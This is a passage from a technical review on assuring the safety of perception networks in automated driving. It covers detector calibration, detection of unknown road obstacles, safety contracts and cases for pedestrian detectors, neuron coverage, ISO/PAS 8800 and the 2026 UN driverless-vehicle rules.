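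Using a stricter evaluation, Kuzucu and colleagues found that a simple post-hoc method beat Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO. Post-hoc methods also sharply reduced calibration error for every detector and dataset in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). But a correction fitted on familiar images may not suit unfamiliar ones. Küppers and colleagues fitted theirs on Cityscapes images from Münster and Lindau and tested it on images from Frankfurt, a mild change. For three-dimensional detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) improves post-hoc corrections in almost all cases by accounting for how densely the training data cover the kind of object being detected.

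A planner also needs the probability that a stretch of road is empty, which calibrated boxes or pixels do not supply. If 1,000 pixels each have a 99.9% probability of being free and are treated as independent, the probability that the whole region is free is only 37%. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) demonstrates the problem with two common detectors. A post-hoc correction reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one size, but for other sizes the error returned to about its original level.

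Even perfect calibration describes groups of detections. Of 100 detections with 90% confidence, ten are wrong, and the confidence does not reveal which ten.

### Sorting right from wrong detections

Riedlinger and colleagues try to narrow this down with a second, much smaller model that uses two kinds of evidence to predict whether a given box is correct.

One kind of clue to whether a detected object is real comes from the detector's output. The clues are the number of overlapping boxes the detector produces for the same object before discarding all but the best, and how far the discarded boxes disagree. The other kind comes from inside the network. Riedlinger and colleagues treat the detector's own prediction as the correct label and calculate the gradient, which indicates how much training on that label would change the weights. A large change suggests that the prediction fits badly with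 what the network has learned.

With the detector's confidence alone, the model ranked a correct box above a wrong one 96.6% of the time on KITTI. With all the evidence, including a third kind that comes from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, it did so 98.6% of the time. Nine well-chosen values were enough to match the full set. Combining the sources improved the results on all three datasets, so the sources are at least partly complementary. The second model's probabilities were also well calibrated.

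Whether this improves detection depends on the measure. Using the second model to filter boxes raised mean average precision, a standard detection score, by less than one point, while the plain confidence gave the best balance between missed objects and false alarms. The second model also can't help when the detector proposes no box for a pedestrian.

### Finding objects that no class covers

A segmentation network has to assign every pixel to one of its known classes, even if the pixel belongs to a lost mattress. Chan and colleagues look for such objects in the probabilities behind that choice. The last step of the network, called softmax, turns its scores into one probability p_s for each class s, and these add up to 1. Their entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

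H = −Σ p_s · log p_s

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the number of classes, ranges from 0 to 1. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, this value is 0 if one class has all the probability, 0.24 if two classes have half each, and 1 if all 19 are equally likely.

Ordinary networks often classify unknown objects with high confidence, so Chan and colleagues train them further to keep finding the right class on Cityscapes and to spread their probabilities evenly across classes on COCO images. The COCO images stand in for everything unknown and need no labels for this.

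They tested the method on two sets of photographs of road obstacles, LostAndFound (without objects from known classes) and RoadObstacle21. The table gives the average precision over all thresholds (100 is best) and the share of harmless road pixels that the method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

| Method | LostAndFound: precision | False alarms | RoadObstacle21: precision | False alarms |
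| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence in the top class | 30.1 | 33.2% | 10.0 | 17.9% |
| SynBoost | 81.7 | 4.6% | 71.3 | 3.2% |
| Trained for high entropy | 77.9 | 9.7% | 76.0 | 1.3% |

SynBoost, the strongest competitor, rebuilds the image from the network's output and compares the result with the original. It did better on LostAndFound but worse on RoadObstacle21, which has more varied roads.

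The results look worse when whole objects are counted. At a low entropy threshold, the network missed 191 obstacles in LostAndFound and raised 8,068 false alarms. A second model like Riedlinger's cut the false alarms to 290 but increased the misses to 308, nearly a fifth of all obstacles. The method could also do worse on objects unlike anything in COCO, since no collection of stand-ins covers everything that might lie on a road.

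Chan and colleagues also want the network to learn unknown objects that keep turning up. They propose these steps:

1. Flag suspicious regions in unlabeled images and cut out a rectangle around each.
2. Run each cutout through an image classifier and keep the list of numbers from its second-to-last layer, which is similar for similar objects.
3. Compress each list to two numbers, so that every cutout becomes a point on a map.
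4. Look for dense clusters on the map and select the densest one that is large enough.
5. Give the flagged pixels in that cluster a new class label, and keep the network's own predictions as labels for all other pixels.
6. Retrain the network with the additional class, mixing in old training images and penalizing departures from its earlier outputs so that it does not forget the old classes.

To test this, they trained a network on Cityscapes without the classes for people. The procedure found a cluster of 91 regions, from 76 images, that showed people. After retraining, the network segmented people with an IoU of 41%, although nobody had labeled people for it. It still missed 43% of the pixels that showed people.

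The average IoU of the old classes fell by only 0.4 points, which Chan and colleagues call marginal. But the network identified only 71% of bicycle pixels, down from 87%, and 37% of motorcycle pixels, down from 63%. Its bicycle and motorcycle labels were correct more often, probably because it no longer labeled riders as bicycles or motorcycles.

For its first step, the experiment used a model that estimates how accurate each predicted segment is, rather than the entropy training. Such a model cannot flag an object that the network has labeled as road. In one test image it missed a dog that the entropy method found. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

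Researchers have since begun to test these abilities together. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) describes a competition that covered calibration, unknown objects and domain shift. In one of its two tracks, participants could train only on Cityscapes, and their networks were then tested on images with fog, snow, lens flare and strange objects on the road. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) relied on vision foundation models, so pretraining appears to help here as well. It may also make the results harder to interpret, because many of the "unknown" objects probably appeared in the foundation model's pretraining data, even if the segmentation network built on it has no class for them.

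## Building a safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Better training and better warnings reduce the risk from a network, but a carmaker still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Burton and colleagues use a pedestrian detector as their example. They start from what society expects and the law requires of an automated car, and work down to the test results that could support a claim of safety.

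### From expectations to a contract

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could still control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, which sets the development and test methods the engineers should use. The standard sets no failure rates for software, and it does not cover cases where a detector runs as designed but still overlooks a pedestrian, for example in the rain.

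ISO 21448, the standard for such cases, covers harm from the limits of a system that works as intended and from misuse that a manufacturer could foresee. Engineers search for dangerous scenarios, remove the danger from those they find, and try to keep the number of undiscovered scenarios small. They must set a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard themselves, because the standard does not specify one.

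Choosing a safety requirement for a pedestrian detector is hard because of what Burton and colleagues call the "semantic gap" between social and legal expectations and technical requirements. People expect an automated car to be safe, but engineers can't test that directly. Even "detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague, because it doesn't specify who counts as a pedestrian, how far away they may be, or how much of them may be hidden. In a learned detector, the training images determine many of these details without anyone having chosen them.

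Burton and colleagues write a safety contract to narrow the gap. The detector has to meet certain guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold, and engineers can then design the rest of the car around those guarantees.

| Part of the contract | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Input domain | All urban situations in which pedestrians could be within sensor range |
| Assumptions | Relevant pedestrians measure 50 to 250 cm and are 3 to 50 m away |
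| Guarantees for each frame | The box is accurate to within 20 cm, the detector finds every pedestrian who is less than half hidden, and its confidence is at least 70% |

The contract presupposes a fusion and monitoring component, which checks the detections for consistency over time and compares them with radar and lidar.

The chapter says the contract may be incomplete, and gaps are easy to find. If "size" means height, a person lying in the road falls outside the assumptions, and another part of the car has to detect them. The guarantee for partly hidden pedestrians is also hard to meet. Both segmentation networks in Grau's occlusion experiment became unreliable well before half of the person was hidden.

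### What a 95% criterion would allow

No learned detector will keep these guarantees in every frame, so the contract needs a tolerated failure rate. Burton and colleagues give the example of a 95% remaining accuracy rate, which is the share of inputs for which the detector is correct and confident enough (say, above 70%), with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. Meeting this criterion should make the probability that the detector and the fusion and monitoring component both miss the same pedestrian "sufficiently low", but they give no figure for that probability.

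Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the detector and the monitor each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05², or 0.25%, which is one pedestrian in 400. With an error correlation of 0.25, Gottschalk's formula for joint failures gives

0.05² + 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.4%

or one pedestrian in 70. To get back to 0.25%, each component would have to miss fewer than 1%. A correlation of 0.25 is what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between networks that saw the same digit from different angles. The value for a camera and a lidar could be lower or higher, and the sample criterion does not mention it.

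The requirement that errors be spread equally matters just as much. A detector could recognize 95% of people overall while missing the same 5%, such as the physician in white clothes in Grau's tests, in every frame. Verifying an equal spread takes a lot of data. Even if the detector makes no mistakes, a tester needs about 60 independent pedestrians per scenario to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%.

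### Four kinds of evidence

Ideally, engineers would measure the failure rate on enough representative images. Burton and colleagues consider this feasible only for trivial examples, so they combine direct measurement with three other kinds of evidence.

For the direct estimate of the residual failure rate, they say a test report on a pedestrian detector has to justify the overlap at which a box counts as correct, because a laxer threshold makes the detector look better. The report also has to weight the errors, since a missed pedestrian may matter more than a false alarm, and some misses may not matter at all. It should break the errors down by type and cause, because an average can hide a dangerous weakness.

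Tests for specific insufficiencies help judge whether that estimate will hold under other conditions. To test for brittleness, engineers collect images with real disturbances such as bad weather, add artificial noise, blur and color shifts to other images, and check whether the detector still performs as required. The chapter illustrates this with a Cityscapes image under artificial rain, which an ordinary network and one with robust training much like Varghese's both segment.

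Design-time controls are measures engineers take before release to find and reduce weaknesses. One is a visual analysis tool that lists every pedestrian in the test images with details such as size, position and how well the network detected them. A plot of size against detection quality showed that the network generally detected taller pedestrians better, but detected some large ones poorly. An analyst selected those points, looked at the corresponding images, and found that some showed people on bicycles.

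This suggests that the network detects cyclists poorly, but Burton and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis to investigate. A proper test would compare cyclists with pedestrians of the same size. The cause could also be inconsistent labelling, with cyclists counted as pedestrians in only some images.

Operation-time controls are meant to limit the harm from remaining weaknesses. For example, a car should detect when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to work. It can compare its location with a map, use a rain sensor, or run an out-of-distribution detector on the camera images. The evidence for such a detector is a report on how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and an argument that its own training and test data were sufficient.

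Burton and colleagues want specialists to produce this evidence together. A method developer proposes a safety measure, a data engineer supplies suitable images, a test engineer designs the tests, and a safety engineer checks that the results are valid. If a measure is ineffective, the team combines it with others or picks a new one. One weakness is that the evidence is not fully independent, because the method developer also runs the tests and helps choose the metrics.

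### Why neuron coverage says little about thorough testing

Much of this evidence comes from tests, so engineers would like a measure of whether they have tested enough. For ordinary software, one such measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to a network's small computing units, or neurons. A neuron counts as covered if its output is non-zero for at least one test image. Gannamaneni and colleagues examined how useful this measure is.

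Researchers ran up to 1,000 inputs through trained and untrained versions of VGG16, an image classifier, and measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated by at least one input. Coverage was already fairly high after a few inputs. In the first layer of an untrained network, neurons behaved much like coin flips. If every image has an even chance of activating a neuron, only about one neuron in 1,000 is still uncovered after ten images. Random noise produced more coverage overall than real photographs, so a tester can raise coverage with meaningless images.

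In a second experiment, Gannamaneni and colleagues tested whether full coverage is possible at all. They trained a tiny network to count how many of four numbers between −1 and 1 are positive. They then used a solver, a program that either finds an input with a required property or proves that none exists. With no limits on the inputs, six were enough to activate every neuron at least once. Within the intended range, full coverage was impossible because no input activates certain neurons in the second and third layers. Five inputs reached the highest coverage possible in that range, but five are too few for a thorough test.

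The solver also searched for inputs that would make every neuron both active and inactive at least once. It needed ten, and seven lay outside the intended range. On each of those seven, the network's error was at least ten times the largest error in training. Aiming for full coverage can therefore fill a test set with cases the network was never meant to handle.

Such proofs are infeasible for the large networks in cars, so if coverage stops at 97%, engineers can't tell whether their test set is incomplete or the remaining neurons can't be activated. They also can't tell from the coverage figure which images to add. A stricter measure counts pairs of neurons in neighboring layers, but VGG16 has about 316,000 neurons and 8.2 billion such pairs. Gannamaneni and colleagues still consider coverage promising in certain respects. Low coverage may well be a useful warning, but high coverage is weak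 evidence in a safety argument, especially since earlier work they cite found little or no correlation between coverage and robustness.

### Joining the evidence

Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. The top goal is a claim about the system, a strategy explains how to divide it into smaller goals, and every branch should end in evidence. Engineers also write down the assumptions, justifications and context. A simplified branch for the detector might look like this:

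- Goal: the detector keeps its contract in rain.
- Strategy: compare its miss rate in dry and rainy images at each distance.
- Evidence: the report on the robustness test.
- Assumption: artificial rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain.

The drawing makes the assumption easy to find and challenge. It does not show how confident a reader should be in the top goal when some of the evidence is statistical and some is expert judgment. Such mixtures are normal, and Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, allows deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative arguments in a safety case (another name for an assurance case). Burton and colleagues leave the question of how to weigh these arguments against each other to future research.

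The authors think a convincing case is possible if the design of the whole system allows for the detector's weaknesses and engineers can determine the remaining failures with sufficient confidence. The second condition seems hard to meet, since the authors doubt that direct tests will give a statistically relevant estimate. The other kinds of evidence would have to make up for this, and the chapter contains no worked example of how they could.

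The authors also acknowledge that a convincing case needs a definition of acceptable risk that society and the law recognize, and they call finding one an open challenge. Without it, engineers might show that a detector meets its contract, but not that the contract is strict enough.

### A complete case for a simulated car

A Swedish team from industry and research tested these ideas with SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object on a collision course, a camera network checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage" rejects images that look unlike the network's training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image, the car brakes.

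The team followed AMLAS, a procedure from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation. The safety case was large even though they kept the operational design domain as simple as possible, limiting it to a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

On about 209,000 test images, the camera network alone produced 0.21 false alarms per 100 images for objects within 80 m, about twice the permitted 0.1. The safety cage reduced this to 0.015. Children were the hardest group to detect, but the network missed 0.8% of them within 50 m, below the limit of 7%. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, the car always braked as soon as the radar detected the danger, and it avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 m away, and braking barely slowed the car.

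The team nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met its requirements, because the top requirement was to brake when a collision is imminent, not to prevent every collision. This is reasonable, since some collisions are unavoidable. But the semantic gap remains, because a system with a complete safety case can still do less than people expect of it.

The numerical limits have the same problem. The team took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of injuries, and then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. The simulator also made the task easier, because the objects meant to provoke false alarms were simple shapes such as cones and spheres. Even so, the safety cage could not reliably tell such shapes from pedestrians at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Even though the car was simulated,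 the industry partners were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might imply liability.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project. It covers categories of evidence and the role of numerical targets, and provides for regular re-evaluation of the argument once the system is in use.

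*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out many of the requirements. Developers must justify their safety requirements and choice of AI technology, and argue that their safety measures are effective in combination. They must also tell those responsible for the surrounding system where the AI falls short or works only for some inputs. This is close to Burton's condition that the system design must allow for the detector's weaknesses.

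Hawkins also sketches how a numerical target could follow from an acceptable risk, using a detector for stop signs:

1. Set the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Estimate how many it will pass, which gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.
3. Work out in how many frames the detector has to find a sign for the car to respond safely.
4. Calculate from speed and braking performance how far away detection has to begin.

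The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m. Burton's 95% and SMIRK's 93% have no such derivation. But Hawkins does not state the permitted number of missed signs, so readers can't check how the 95% for stop signs follows from it.

KI Absicherung may plausibly have influenced the specification, but this is not well documented. In June 2022 Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project's results would go to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee. The published specification has much in common with Burton's chapter, including a causal model of errors and measures for design and operation. But the announcement doesn't show what the committee adopted, and the introduction does not mention the project. The similarities could also come from shared sources, since both build on ISO 21448.

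The specification is already due for revision, according to a status code dated February 2026 in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue. Work on a companion report on how to apply it began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026).

### The successor projects

Safe AI Engineering builds directly on KI Absicherung. It runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the partners are again working on pedestrian detection, this time in three use cases of increasing complexity and over the whole life of the system, including monitoring after release. They write safety requirements as design contracts and want to quantify how far a system meets them. That would address the question of how to combine evidence, which Burton and colleagues left open. The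 partners include TÜV AI.Lab and the German Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, whose involvement may help the method become a basis for official approval.

The safe.trAIn project addressed a similar problem for a driverless regional train, which has to detect obstacles on the track. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe a safety argument that draws on data quality, robustness, uncertainty and explainability. The main difficulty was connecting machine learning with the existing approval process for railways, so the mismatch between learned systems and older safety rules affects trains as well as cars.

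### Safety cases in the UN rules of 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The rules are built around a safety case, and manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after release. The proposed technical regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world tests.

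Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft rules avoided a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a session in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

This answers part of the objection to Burton's chapter. Regulators have now agreed to judge the whole car against a competent human driver, which may be a stricter standard than the average driver in the guidelines that Burton and colleagues used. They have not translated that standard into a tolerable miss rate for a pedestrian detector, so manufacturers still have to derive and defend one.

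The rules may become more specific. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. China's representative said in January that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions. Stricter technical criteria may therefore come from national rules first.
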